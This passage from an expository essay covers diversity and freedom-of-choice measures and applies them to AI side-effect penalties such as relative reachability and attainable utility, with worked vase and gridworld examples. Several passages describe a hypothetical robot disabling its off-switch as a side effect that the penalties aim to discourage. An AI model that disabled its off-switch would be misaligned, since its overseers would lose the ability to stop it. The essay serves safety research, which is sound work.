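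The dissimilarities are enough to determine diversity in a *hierarchical model*, where any two attributes either have no members in common or one contains the other. Biological classification has this structure, since every mammal is a vertebrate. The example of the train and the two cars has it too, because "blue" and "red" lie entirely within "car". Nehring and Puppe show that a new option always increases diversity by its dissimilarity from the nearest existing option if and only if the attributes form a hierarchy. Weitzman's first formula is therefore right in exactly this case.

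In a hierarchy, an attribute's weight can be computed from the dissimilarities of any option that has it. The weight is that option's dissimilarity from the nearest option without the attribute, minus its dissimilarity from the furthest option with it. For "car", starting from either car, the weight is $10 - 1 = 9$.

If the train is blue too, the attributes "blue" and "car" overlap at the blue car, but neither contains the other, so they no longer form a hierarchy. They still fit a *line model*, which arranges the options in a row so that every attribute covers an unbroken stretch. Here the order is blue train, blue car, red car. Whales create the same kind of overlap, because they are mammals like rhinoceroses and live in the ocean like sharks.

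The line model leads to the earlier rule of adding up the distances between neighbours, plus the value of the first option. Its attributes explain why measuring holidays in weeks made the middle one worthless. The weight that belongs to the two-week holiday alone is

$$d(1, 2) + d(2, 3) - d(1, 3)$$

With distances in weeks, this is $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, so the two-week holiday has no weighted attribute that both the shorter and the longer one lack. If the distance for a two-week gap is 1.5, the weight is $1 + 1 - 1.5 = 0.5$.

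Nehring and Puppe prove a general version of this result. When dissimilarity depends only on the size of the gap, it fits the line model if and only if it is a concave function of the gap, meaning that each extra week adds no more than the one before. If each extra week adds strictly less, the measure is higher for even spacing. Suppose gaps of one, two and three weeks have dissimilarities of 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Holidays of one, three and five weeks then add up to $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$, while holidays of one, two and five weeks add up to $1 + 1.75 = 2.75$.

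Lines and hierarchies are both *acyclic*, meaning that their attributes don't link options in a ring. The blue train, the blue car and the red car form a chain. Adding a red train closes the chain into a ring, because "red" links it to the red car and "train" links it to the blue train. Under a mild technical condition, attributes are acyclic exactly when dissimilarities and the values of single options determine diversity and greater dissimilarity never lowers it.

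According to Nehring and Puppe, the only formula that can then turn dissimilarities into diversity is the length of a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network of links that connects all the options in a set. For the train and the two cars, the tree has one link of length 1 and one of length 10. A computer can find such a tree quickly, whereas computing Weitzman's general recursion is NP-hard.

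### Equal distances, unequal diversity

Attributes usually form rings when options vary in several independent ways. In the *hypercube model*, each option is a string of zeros and ones, one digit for each yes-or-no feature, and every attribute is a *subcube*. A subcube fixes some of the digits and leaves the rest open. Nehring and Puppe give an example with four digits, which one can read as descriptions of cars:

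| Car | Electric | Seven seats | Automatic | Four-wheel drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $c$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In both $S_1 = \{a, b, c, x_1\}$ and $S_2 = \{a, b, c, x_2\}$, any two cars differ in exactly two features, so the distance between them is 2. Weitzman's measure, the minimum spanning tree and every other measure that uses only the distances within a set therefore give the two sets the same value. But $S_2$ contains no car with seven seats, while $S_1$ includes both possibilities for every feature.

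Nehring and Puppe conclude that $S_1$ is unambiguously more diverse if all subcubes with the same number of open digits have the same positive weight. Counting the subcubes confirms this. There are 81 in total, because each of the four digits can be 0, 1 or open. $S_1$ has at least one car in 47 of them, and $S_2$ in 46. The counts differ only for subcubes that fix exactly one digit, where $S_1$ has cars in all eight and $S_2$ in seven.

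The conclusion depends on using subcubes as the attributes. Gustafsson's expected compromise, the average distance between the car a person wants and the nearest one available, gives the opposite ranking. If a person is equally likely to want any of the sixteen possible cars, the expected compromise is 1.125 features for $S_1$ and 1 for $S_2$. The four cars in $S_1$ are clustered, since each differs in one feature from the same missing car, 0010. Someone who wants the opposite car, 1101, has to accept three differences, whereas nobody choosing from $S_2$ has to accept more than two.

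Expected compromise also fits Nehring and Puppe's model, but with different attributes. Each possible car defines four attributes: "within 0 features of it", "within 1", "within 2" and "within 3". The compromise for a person who wants that car is the number of these attributes that no available car has. Reducing the expected compromise therefore means adding such attributes, each with a weight of 1/16. A buyer who needs seven seats and doesn't care about the rest should prefer $S_1$, while a buyer with one exact car in mind will on average get closer to it with $S_2$. Which set is more diverse depends on which of these attributes matter, so we can't tell from the distances within the sets.

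Using only subcubes as attributes makes the model much smaller. Sixteen cars have 65,535 possible attributes, of which only 81 are subcubes. Nehring and Puppe note that the model can be simplified further by making each subcube's weight a product of separate numbers for the features. This takes three numbers per feature, or 12 for the cars and 300 for the room with 100 vases. The assumption makes the model practical, but it prevents a combination of features from having its own special weight.

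### Giving every attribute the same weight

Suppose someone has no idea which attributes matter and gives them all the same positive weight $w$. A short proof shows that her diversity measure then ranks sets of options by how many options they contain.

Let there be $n$ possible options, and let $S$ contain $k$ of them. Every non-empty set of options is an attribute, so there are $2^n - 1$ attributes. The ones missing from $S$ are the non-empty sets made up entirely of the other $n - k$ options, and there are $2^{n-k} - 1$ of those. Subtracting gives

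$$v(S) = w\,\big(2^n - 2^{n-k}\big)$$

The only fact about $S$ in this formula is its size $k$, and the value rises with $k$. This is the cardinality rule.

The train and the two cars have seven attributes: one for each vehicle alone, "car", "the train or the red car", "the train or the blue car" and one that all three share. With $w = 1$, any one vehicle has a diversity of 4, any two have 6 and all three have 7. The two cars are as diverse as the train and either car, because "car" has the same weight as each attribute that the train shares with only one car.

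A set's diversity value also depends only on its size if each attribute's weight depends only on how many options have it, because any two sets of the same size contain members of the same number of attributes of each size. The formula for recovering the weights proves the converse, so a diversity function follows the cardinality rule only if attributes with equally many members have equal weights. Anyone who accepts the model and measures diversity by counting options must therefore give "car" the same weight as "the train or the red car".

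That common weight may be zero. If each attribute with positive weight belongs to only one option, and these weights are all equal, the diversity of a set is proportional to its size. So a person can arrive at counting options by treating every conceivable similarity as equally important or by ignoring similarity altogether.

Philosophers know a closely related result as the "theorem of the ugly duckling", which Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, explains that if every possible predicate counts as a property, an ugly duckling and a swan share as many properties as two swans do. With $n$ basic descriptions, of which each thing satisfies exactly one, any two things with different descriptions share $2^{n-2}$ properties, and each has another $2^{n-2}$ that the other lacks. If resemblance is the number of properties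 they share divided by the number that at least one of them has, it is always 1/3.

Blumson argues that restricting which properties count, for example by denying that "the train or the red car" is a real property, often fails to help. If only the basic descriptions count, two different things have no properties in common, so every pair has a resemblance of 0 instead of 1/3. He finds the same fault in the philosopher David Armstrong's theory, which excludes properties formed with "not" or "or" but allows those formed with "and". Its rules imply that each thing has only one property.

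Blumson's own solution is to weight properties by how important or natural they are. Philosophers disagree about whether such weights reflect people's interests, as Nelson Goodman thought, or objective facts about the world, as David Lewis did. Blumson suggests that joining two properties with "and" should never produce a lower weight than either had, while joining them with "or" should never produce a higher one. These rules leave many weights undecided. For example, he thinks "red or orange" should have more weight than "yellow or purple", although both have the same logical form.

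Nehring and Puppe consider "is a mammal and lives in the ocean" natural if both its parts are, but "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" artificial. They therefore prefer families of attributes with a recognisable pattern, such as intervals on a line, to families pruned one attribute at a time. Under the interval pattern, "weighs between 3 and 5 kilograms" can have positive weight, but "weighs an odd number of grams" cannot.

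### The diversity of a committee

In *Preference diversity*, Ammann and Puppe (2025) apply the model to groups of decision makers. They represent each member by a ranking of the alternatives and compare eight families of attributes.

In the *plurality model*, an attribute specifies only which alternative comes first. Suppose three members rank three alternatives as $abc$, $acb$ and $cab$, from best to worst, and a fourth with the ranking $cba$ joins. She adds no diversity under this model because someone already puts $c$ first, even though she is the only member who prefers $b$ to $a$. She does add diversity under the *Condorcet model*, whose attributes are comparisons such as "ranks $b$ above $a$". A weakness of this model is that two members with exactly opposite rankings already supply every possible comparison, even if there are fifty alternatives. In the *cardinality model*, each attribute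 belongs to a single ranking. If these attributes have equal weights, diversity is the number of different rankings.

Some attractive measures don't fit the model. One is the number of *Pareto optimal* alternatives, where an alternative is Pareto optimal if there is no other that every member prefers to it. With one member who ranks $abc$, only $a$ is optimal, and adding a member who ranks $acb$ doesn't change the count. But if the committee starts with members who rank $abc$ and $bca$, adding the same member raises the count from two to three, because someone now prefers $c$ to $b$. The new member adds more to the larger committee, so the count isn't submodular. With three alternatives, the implied weight of the attribute "does not put $a$ last" is $-1$.

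Ammann and Puppe's approach counts a ranking once, however many members hold it, and they regard this neglect of frequency as a major limitation. Biologists often use indices that account for frequency, such as the Simpson index, which is based on the chance that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same type. But Nehring and Puppe point out that the usual indices of this sort treat any two types as equally different, so they ignore degrees of similarity, as the cardinality rule does.

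Even a sensible list of attributes may not settle which of two committees is more diverse. Ammann and Puppe compare one committee with the rankings $abc$ and $cba$ and another with $abc$ and $bca$. The first has all six pairwise comparisons but only five exact ranks, such as "$a$ is first", because both members put $b$ second. The second has five comparisons and six exact ranks. If each comparison has weight $p$ and each exact rank has weight $q$, the totals are $6p + 5q$ and $5p + 6q$, so the first committee is more diverse if and only if $p > q$.

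One way to choose such weights is by how much the people affected value each attribute. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025), which applies the model to competing technologies, sets each attribute's weight to the total value consumers assign to it.

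## Diversity as the value of options under unknown preferences

Having different options is useful partly because people don't yet know what they will want. A traveller with uncertain plans who already has a red car gains a lot from also having a train, but very little from also having a blue car. Some economists therefore value a set of options by what it is worth to someone whose preferences are still unknown. Two options then count as similar if anyone who likes one would like the other about as much.

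### Sen's objection to counting

Sen objected to the cardinality rule mainly because it ignores how good the options are. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, adapts one of Sen's examples. One person can choose among options described as great, terrific and wonderful, and another among options described as bad, awful and dismal. Everyone prefers each of the first person's options to each of the second's. The cardinality rule ranks their freedom of choice as equal because both have three options.

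The standard economic alternative is the *best-option rule*, which values a set of options by the one the person would choose and gives no value to the others. Foster describes Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Under the best-option rule, Jill has as much freedom when civil engineering is the only job open to her as when she can enter any profession.

In 1991 Sen proposed a ranking that uses both the number of options and their quality. A set $A$ ranks at least as high as a set $B$ if each option in $B$ can be paired with a different option in $A$ that is at least as good. This puts the three good options above the three poor ones. But it can't rank the great option alone against the bad and awful ones together, because one option can't be paired with two. Foster reports that with five options in strict order of preference, the ranking leaves about 15 per cent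 of comparisons between sets undecided. It also doesn't discount near-duplicates. If a traveller likes trains and cars equally, two cars rank equal to a train and a car.

### Preferences a person might have

Valuing the options Jill doesn't choose is easier to justify if she might come to prefer teaching to engineering. In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu suggested judging freedom by all the preferences that a reasonable person in someone's position might have. One rule of this kind counts only the options that would be the best choice in the set under at least one of those preferences.

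Foster (1993), in *Notes on Effective Freedom*, also starts from a list of possible preferences. A set $A$ offers at least as much *effective freedom* as $B$ if, under every preference on the list, $A$ contains an option at least as good as everything in $B$. The best option in $A$ may differ from one preference to another.

This ranking often gives no answer, since one preference may favour $A$ and another $B$. Foster extends it by counting. For each set $A$, he finds every option that $A$ makes unnecessary or already contains:

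$$D(A) = \{\, y : \text{under every possible preference, some } x \in A \text{ is at least as good as } y \,\}$$

He then ranks sets by the size of $D(A)$. In the example based on Sen's, suppose people may rank the good options in any order among themselves, and likewise the poor ones. The great option alone scores 4, because it makes all three poor options unnecessary. The three poor options together score 3, and the three good ones score 6.

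The result depends on which preferences are on the list. If there is only one, $D(A)$ contains everything that is no better than the best option in $A$, so Foster's count gives the best-option rule. If every possible ordering of the options is on the list, no option makes another unnecessary, so $D(A)$ is $A$ and the count gives the cardinality rule. The cardinality rule therefore corresponds to knowing nothing about what people might prefer.

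But even a well-chosen list of preferences doesn't solve the problem of near-duplicates. Suppose everyone ranks a red car and a blue car next to each other, both above the train or both below it, but some people prefer red and others blue. Neither car then makes the other unnecessary, so the two cars score 2, the same as the train and the red car. The rule that counts possible best choices gives the same tie, because an ordering records which car someone prefers but not how slight the preference is.

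### The expected value of the best option

To take account of how much people care, a measure needs numbers for the strength of each preference. In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied what he called *preference for flexibility*, the wish to keep options open because one's tastes may change. In his model, a person first chooses a set of options, then learns her tastes, and then picks the best option in the set. If taste $k$ has probability $p_k$ and gives option $x$ a value of $u_k(x)$, the set is worth

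$$V(S) = \sum_k p_k \max_{x \in S} u_k(x)$$

To apply this to the three vehicles, suppose a traveller has a one-half chance of wanting the train, a one-quarter chance of wanting a red car and a one-quarter chance of wanting a blue car. If she wants the train, she values it at 10 and either car at 0. If she wants a red car, she values the red car at 10, the blue car at 9 and the train at 0. If she wants a blue car, she values the blue car at 10, the red car at 9 and the train at 0.

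| Available options | Expected value of the best option |
|---|---|
| Red car | 4.75 |
| Red car, blue car | 5 |
| Train, red car | 9.75 |
| Train, red car, blue car | 10 |

When the red car is already available, adding the blue car raises the value of the options by only 0.25, while adding the train raises it by 5. This difference comes entirely from the traveller's possible tastes, so no one had to judge how similar the vehicles are.

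The formula is submodular, like the reduction in Gustafsson's expected compromise, because for any given set of preferences, a new option adds only the amount by which it beats the best option already available.

Foster illustrates the approach with a film-goer, Kamala, who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. One film is worth 5 to her on a dance night and $-5$ on a fight night. Another is worth $-3$ on a dance night and 3 on a fight night, and a third is worth 0 on either. If both moods are equally likely, each film alone has an expected value of 0. The first two films together have an expected value of 4, because she can choose between them once she knows her mood. Adding the third film leaves the value at 4, since she would never choose it.

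The third film becomes useful if Kamala has to buy a ticket before she knows her mood. Foster reports Sen's argument that the right ranking depends on whether people choose before or after they learn their preferences. Someone who must choose early may want an option that is tolerable whatever their tastes turn out to be. The model suits a household robot that receives its next request before acting, but is less suitable for one that has to guess what its owner will want.

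The economist Kenneth Arrow adopted the same formula as a measure of freedom in 1995. Foster shows that it reproduces the cardinality rule if every ordering of the options is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Foster thinks this shows that counting rests on unrealistic assumptions. Few people, for example, are as likely to rank the train between the red car and the blue car as to rank it first or last.

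### Diversity functions as a special case

A diversity function adds up the weights of all attributes found in at least one member of a set. Nehring and Puppe note that one can also interpret their model in terms of option value. To see why, give each attribute $A$ a taste that is all or nothing:

$$u_A(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ has attribute } A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

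The best option in $S$ is then worth 1 if some member has the attribute and 0 if none does. If the probability of each taste is proportional to $\lambda_A$, the weight of the attribute, Kreps's formula gives

$$V(S) = \frac{1}{\sum_A \lambda_A} \sum_{A \,:\, A \cap S \neq \emptyset} \lambda_A$$

This is the diversity function divided by the total weight. With the earlier weights of 10 for "train", 9 for "car" and 1 for each colour, the two cars have a diversity of 11 out of a total weight of 21, so they have about a 52 per cent chance of satisfying a randomly chosen taste. The train and the red car have about a 95 per cent chance.

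The reverse also holds, because any set of graded tastes can be broken into all-or-nothing ones. The traveller who values a red car at 10 and a blue car at 9 wants "a car" with a strength of 9 and "red" with a strength of 1. Multiplying these strengths by the probabilities of her possible tastes and adding the results gives weights of 5 for "train", 4.5 for "car" and 0.25 for each colour. These weights reproduce every number in the table of expected values. Kreps's formula gives a diversity function whenever no option has a negative value.

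An attribute can therefore have a large weight either because many people might want it or because a few might want it very much. The formula uses only the product of probability and strength, so both cases can give a set the same value.

Nehring and Puppe also justify diversity functions for choices between uncertain outcomes, such as conservation policies that may or may not save a species. For a person who maximises expected value, the valuation of sets is a diversity function if and only if she never prefers one policy to another that makes every attribute at least as likely to survive.

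### Combining diversity with quality

Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, measure diversity and quality together. They describe an option by its level on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility, where more is always better. An option *dominates* a combination of levels if it does at least as well on every dimension. Let $A^D$ be all the combinations that at least one option in $A$ dominates. The set is then worth

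$$\Phi(A) = \int_{A^D} \phi(v(a)) \, da$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value the person puts on a combination $a$, and $\phi$ adjusts how much high values count compared with low ones. With two dimensions, each option covers a rectangle, and the measure is the area of the rectangles' union, weighted by $\phi(v(a))$.

An exact duplicate adds nothing to this area, and neither does an option that is worse in every respect. Fayard and colleagues give the example of someone who can walk to work and gains nothing from also being able to hop there on one leg. They compare three sets, using the sum of the two levels as the value of a combination:

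| Options | Best option | $\phi = v$ | $\phi = v^2$ | $\phi = \sqrt{v}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3) | 13 | 195 | 1,540 | 74.0 |
| Eight options from (1, 8) to (8, 1) | 9 | 204 | 1,302 | 84.0 |
| (2, 10) and (5, 5) | 12 | 210 | 1,476 | 83.5 |

The choice of $\phi$ changes which set ranks first. Squaring the values favours the single excellent option, while taking square roots favours the eight modest ones. Fayard and colleagues see this dependence as a strength, because people differ in how much they value having a choice for its own sake. They leave how to determine a person's $\phi$ to future work.

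Their measure is also a diversity function. Each combination of levels is an attribute with weight $\phi(v(a))$ that belongs to every option dominating it. In Kreps's terms, each attribute represents a person who needs at least those levels and has no use for more.

Used as a side-effect penalty, the measure would give no value to an option that scores zero on any dimension. Suppose someone scores the vase out of 10 for how well it can be displayed and how well it can hold flowers. A free vase gets (10, 10), a vase sealed in glass gets (10, 0) and a heap of shards gets (0, 0). The 98 heaps no longer distort the result as they did with counting. But (10, 0) covers no area, so the sealed vase is worth nothing, just like the shards. The general method for computing the measure is also slow. With more than two dimensions, it goes through every subset of the undominated options, and 50 such options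 have more than a thousand trillion subsets.

### Attainable utility

Attainable utility applies the idea of unknown preferences to an AI agent. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ in addition to its task. $Q_i(s, a)$ is the discounted reward the agent can expect under $R_i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards pursues $R_i$ as well as it can. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing and $\beta$ for the scaling factor, the penalty is

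$$\beta \cdot \frac{\sum_i \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)}$$

Dividing by the total value of doing nothing makes the penalty independent of the units in which someone measures the auxiliary rewards.

The penalty applies to gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from disabling its off-switch. Turner and colleagues consider a robot that is about to be switched off. By disabling the switch, it would become much better able to pursue almost any goal than if it did nothing. The penalty therefore also covers gains that nobody minds, such as a robot becoming better at what people want.

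Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability belongs to the same family. Both penalties compare how much the agent could achieve from the baseline with how much it can achieve now, and average over a list of goals. Relative reachability is the case where each state has its own reward function, which equals 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and only losses count. This assumes that the agent can't collect the reward for the same state twice in one episode.

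In a simple case, the attainable utility penalty is also a loss of value under Kreps's formula. Suppose chance plays no part, the agent is very patient, and it can stay in any state it can reach. Under each auxiliary reward function, its best plan is to go to the reachable state with the highest reward and stay there, and the plan's value is that reward times a constant. Averaging over the reward functions gives the expected value of the best option, with reward functions in place of tastes. If an action only removes states from the reachable set, the average penalty before scaling is the resulting drop in that expected value. If an action also makes new states reachable, the penalty can be larger than the net change, because gains don't cancel losses.

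### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small gridworlds. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square in four of them and for rescuing a vase in the fifth, Offset. A hidden score subtracted 2 points for a particular side effect. By default, they used 30 reward functions, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The version that passed every test had a perfect model of the environment and could look nine steps ahead.

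| Test | Side effect | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

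Attainable utility did better than relative reachability, which failed two tests because in this comparison it used the older inaction baseline and counted only losses. The gap was not due to how the two methods measure options. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains. A version of attainable utility that learned by trial and error, without looking ahead, also failed Correction, because disabling the switch makes little difference in the first step.

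Turner and colleagues take the success of just five random reward functions as evidence that the agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated. One action can interfere with many unrelated goals. For example, someone who spends the day hiking is further from the airport and has less time for woodworking.

This is a reasonable explanation for the gridworlds. An agent that has been switched off cannot pursue any goal, and a crate stuck in a corner rules out every arrangement with the crate elsewhere. These outcomes remove a large part of the reachable set, so they reduce what the agent can achieve under almost any reward function. Breaking a vase can be different if it removes only a few of the states in the agent's description of the world.

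### Independent rewards lead back to counting

When the rewards for different states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected value of the best of $n$ states is

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The $n$ random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $n + 1$ gaps with the same expected length. Only one gap lies above the highest point, so that point's expected value is $n/(n + 1)$. This value depends only on $n$ and rises with it, so the measure ranks reachable sets by the number of states they contain. For equally likely orderings, Arrow's formula gives this value multiplied by one more than the total number of options.

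In the example with one free vase, one sealed vase and 98 heaps of shards, the robot begins with 100 reachable states, worth $100/101 \approx 0.9901$. Breaking the vase leaves 98 states, worth $98/99 \approx 0.9899$, and sealing it leaves one, worth 0.5. The loss is therefore about 0.0002 for breaking the vase and 0.49 for sealing it.

The penalty for sealing is now about 2,450 times the penalty for breaking, compared with about fifty times under relative reachability. Random rewards make the distortion worse because the best of 98 heaps almost certainly has a reward close to 1. Losing the free vase then hardly matters, since some arrangement of shards will probably be nearly as good.

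The agent also uses a limited sample of reward functions. Breaking the vase lowers the best available reward only for a reward function whose highest-reward state is the free or the sealed vase, and the chance of that is 2 per cent. The chance that the sample contains no such function is 90 per cent with five reward functions and still 55 per cent with thirty, and the penalty for breaking the vase is then zero. Sealing the vase, by contrast, lowers the best available reward for 99 per cent of reward functions.

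Now suppose each reward function gives the same reward to all 98 heaps, because nobody cares how the shards lie. There are then three independent rewards instead of 100:

| Rewards | Value at the start | Loss from breaking | Loss from sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for every state | 0.9901 | 0.0002 | 0.4901 |
| One for each kind of outcome | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The two rows differ only in the assumption about what people might want. The robot, the room and the list of states are the same. The two losses are equal because breaking and sealing each leave only one of the three kinds of outcome available, and the rewards don't reflect that most owners would rather have a sealed vase than a broken one. To include that preference, the designer would have to give intact vases higher rewards on average.

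### Correlated rewards

Giving all heaps the same reward has the same effect as merging them into one state. Unlike merging, random rewards can also represent partial similarity. The rewards for two states can be *correlated*, so that a reward function that gives one a high reward usually does the same for the other.

To see the effect, let the rewards for two options follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be $r$. Assume that they are jointly normal, so that their difference is also normal. The larger of any two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them:

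$$\max(x, y) = \frac{x + y}{2} + \frac{|x - y|}{2}$$

The average has an expected value of 0. The difference $x - y$ has a variance of $2 - 2r$, and the expected size of a normal variable with mean 0 is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The expected value of the better option is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2} \sqrt{2 - 2r} \, \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - r}{\pi}}$$

A single option has an expected value of 0, so this is what a person gains from being able to choose between two. The gain is 0.56 if the rewards are independent, 0.13 if their correlation is 0.95, and 0 if it is 1. Cote similarly suggests that two options are more dissimilar the less likely a person is to be indifferent between them. Here, the gain is proportional to the standard deviation of the difference between the two rewards, so dissimilarity depends on how much a person's valuations of the two options tend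 to differ.

For three options, the expected value of the best is half the sum of the values of the three pairs. If the rewards for the two cars have a correlation of 0.95 and all other pairs of vehicles are independent, the sets compare as follows:

| Available options | Expected value of the best option | Weitzman's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue car | 0.13 | 1 |
| Train, red car | 0.56 | 10 |
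| Train, red car, blue car | 0.63 | 11 |
| Train, ferry, bicycle | 0.85 | 20 |

The two measures rank the sets in the same order. Weitzman's measure requires distances between the options as input, while the expected value of the best option requires correlations between their rewards.

With many near-duplicates, the correlation has to be very high. Suppose the rewards for the free vase, the sealed vase and any heap of shards are independent, but the rewards for any two heaps have a correlation of $r$. An approximate calculation gives these losses:

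| Correlation between heaps | Loss from breaking | Loss from sealing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 2.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, sealing the vase loses three times as much option value as breaking it. The small differences between the heaps add value because someone choosing among 98 of them can pick the one she likes best. But the best of many independent normal rewards rises only roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so describing the shards a hundred times more finely would raise the value of the heaps by far less than a factor of two.

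Correlation between rewards thus takes the place of a similarity measure in attainable utility. Turner and colleagues observed a different correlation, between the agent's abilities to pursue different goals. In their tests, the rewards for different states were independent, but these abilities rose and fell together because the same actions cut off many states at once. This correlation helps the agent detect large losses, but it doesn't enable the agent to recognize that two heaps of shards are nearly the same. The designer has to put that information into the auxiliary rewards, for example by using rewards learned from real tasks.

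Computation also limits how many goals the agent can consider. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists the need to work out the best behaviour for every auxiliary reward function as a limitation of the original method. With a small sample, it matters a great deal whether the rewards resemble what people might ask for. With five reward functions that assign all shards the same value, the agent would often detect the loss of the vase, but with five that assign each heap an independent value, it would usually miss the loss.

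## Building a similarity-weighted side-effect penalty

A designer can also put similarity into the penalty directly, instead of hoping that a sample of reward functions will reflect it.

### Weights for single states

Krakovna and colleagues suggest multiplying each state's loss by a weight $w_s$, which a designer might learn from human feedback:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{s} w_s \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

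This weighting can correct the imbalance between kinds of outcome in the environment with one free vase, one sealed vase and 98 heaps of shards. Suppose the free vase and the sealed vase each get a weight of 1/3, and the heaps share the remaining third, at 1/294 each. Breaking the vase and sealing it then both have a penalty of 2/3, instead of 0.02 and 0.99 respectively.

But the weights still add up within each kind. Suppose the vase is already broken when the robot arrives, and one of the 98 arrangements is a heap at the bottom of a bin that the robot can't empty. Throwing the shards away makes the other 97 arrangements unreachable, so the penalty is 97/294, or about 0.33. This is half the penalty for breaking the vase, even though the robot only tidied up.

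Giving shards a smaller total weight would fix this case but not the general problem. If a patient needs one of 98 identical doses of a medicine, the penalty should be small for destroying 97 of them and large for destroying the last. With fixed weights, the penalty for destroying the last dose is no larger than for any other dose with the same weight. Fixed weights fail here because they ignore which other states the agent can still reach, and Pattanaik and Xu's independence axiom has the same fault.

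### Weights for attributes

A set of options loses a shared attribute only when it loses the last option that has it. This suggests replacing the states in the penalty with the attributes of Nehring and Puppe's diversity functions. Let $R(s; A)$ be the reachability of an attribute $A$, calculated like the reachability of a state, except that the agent succeeds as soon as it reaches any state with the attribute. With weights $\lambda_A$ that add up to 1, the penalty is

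$$d_\lambda(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{A} \lambda_A \max\big(R(s'_t; A) - R(s_t; A),\; 0\big)$$

This attribute penalty is an invented combination of the two literatures, with no experiments behind it, but it is a small step from existing penalties. Krakovna and colleagues describe a general family of the form

$$\sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

where $x$ ranges over sources of value, $V_x$ is how much of that value the agent can get from a state, and $f$ determines whether only losses count or gains as well. Here the sources of value are attributes instead of states or reward functions. If every attribute belongs to a single state and all the weights are equal, the attribute penalty is relative reachability.

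Let the vase's attributes be "free", "sealed" and "broken", with a weight of 1/3 each. Breaking the vase and sealing it each have a penalty of 2/3, as before. Throwing the shards away now has no penalty, because the robot can still reach a state in which the vase is broken.

When transitions are deterministic and reachability doesn't depend on distance, the penalty measures the loss of diversity in the states the agent can reach. Let $S$ be the agent's current reachable set and $S'$ the set it could reach from the baseline. $R(s_t; A)$ is 1 if at least one state in $S$ has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and the baseline's value is determined by $S'$ in the same way. An attribute adds its weight to the penalty only if some state in $S'$ has it and no state in $S$ does.

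The diversity of both sets together, $v(S \cup S')$, is the weight of all attributes found in either. Subtracting $v(S)$ removes every attribute the agent can still reach and leaves exactly those that contribute to the penalty:

$$d_\lambda(s_t; s'_t) = v(S \cup S') - v(S)$$

The penalty is the diversity that the baseline's options would add to the options the agent has now. Because diversity functions are submodular, a lost option adds less to the penalty if the agent has kept similar ones, which is how the penalty should work.

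The weights can reflect more than what people are likely to request. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, gives the example of Ann, who is so loyal to the government that she would never criticise it. The option to criticise it has no instrumental value to her, but many people would still object if the government took that option away. Sher therefore combines the value of using options with the value of having access to them, and proves that under certain conditions the combination must be a weighted average. A designer could likewise protect the attribute "a person can switch the robot off" even if nobody is likely to do so.

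### Replacing the sushi with a vase

If the penalty for lost diversity were the difference between the two totals, $v(S') - v(S)$, an agent could make up for destroying the sushi by putting a vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to penalties on net change.

In an invented example, "sushi" and "vase" have a weight of 0.4 each and "something on the belt" has a weight of 0.2. Suppose only the sushi is available from the baseline and only the vase from the agent's current state. Each set has a diversity of 0.6, so the difference is 0. Their union has a diversity of 1, so the attribute penalty is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, the weight of "sushi".

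The relation between the two penalties is

$$v(S \cup S') - v(S) = \big[v(S') - v(S)\big] + \big[v(S \cup S') - v(S')\big]$$

The last bracket is the diversity the agent has added to what was available from the baseline. Subtracting totals lets this gain offset what the agent destroyed.

The two formulas can differ only if the agent can reach something it couldn't reach from the baseline, which may happen when the environment changes on its own.

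A designer who also wants to penalize gains, for example to discourage a robot from disabling its off-switch, can add the last bracket a second time, which makes the penalty $2v(S \cup S') - v(S) - v(S')$.

The attribute penalty still permits some substitution. In the example, replacing the sushi with a vase avoids the 0.2 penalty for losing "something on the belt", and replacing it with an identical dish of sushi avoids the whole penalty. That is reasonable for sushi, but the penalty may also be zero if a robot breaks a vase that someone's grandmother made and buys one that looks the same. To prevent this, the designer has to include an attribute that only the original vase has. How far one thing can replace another therefore depends on how the designer divides weight between shared and individual attributes.

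### An effective number of options

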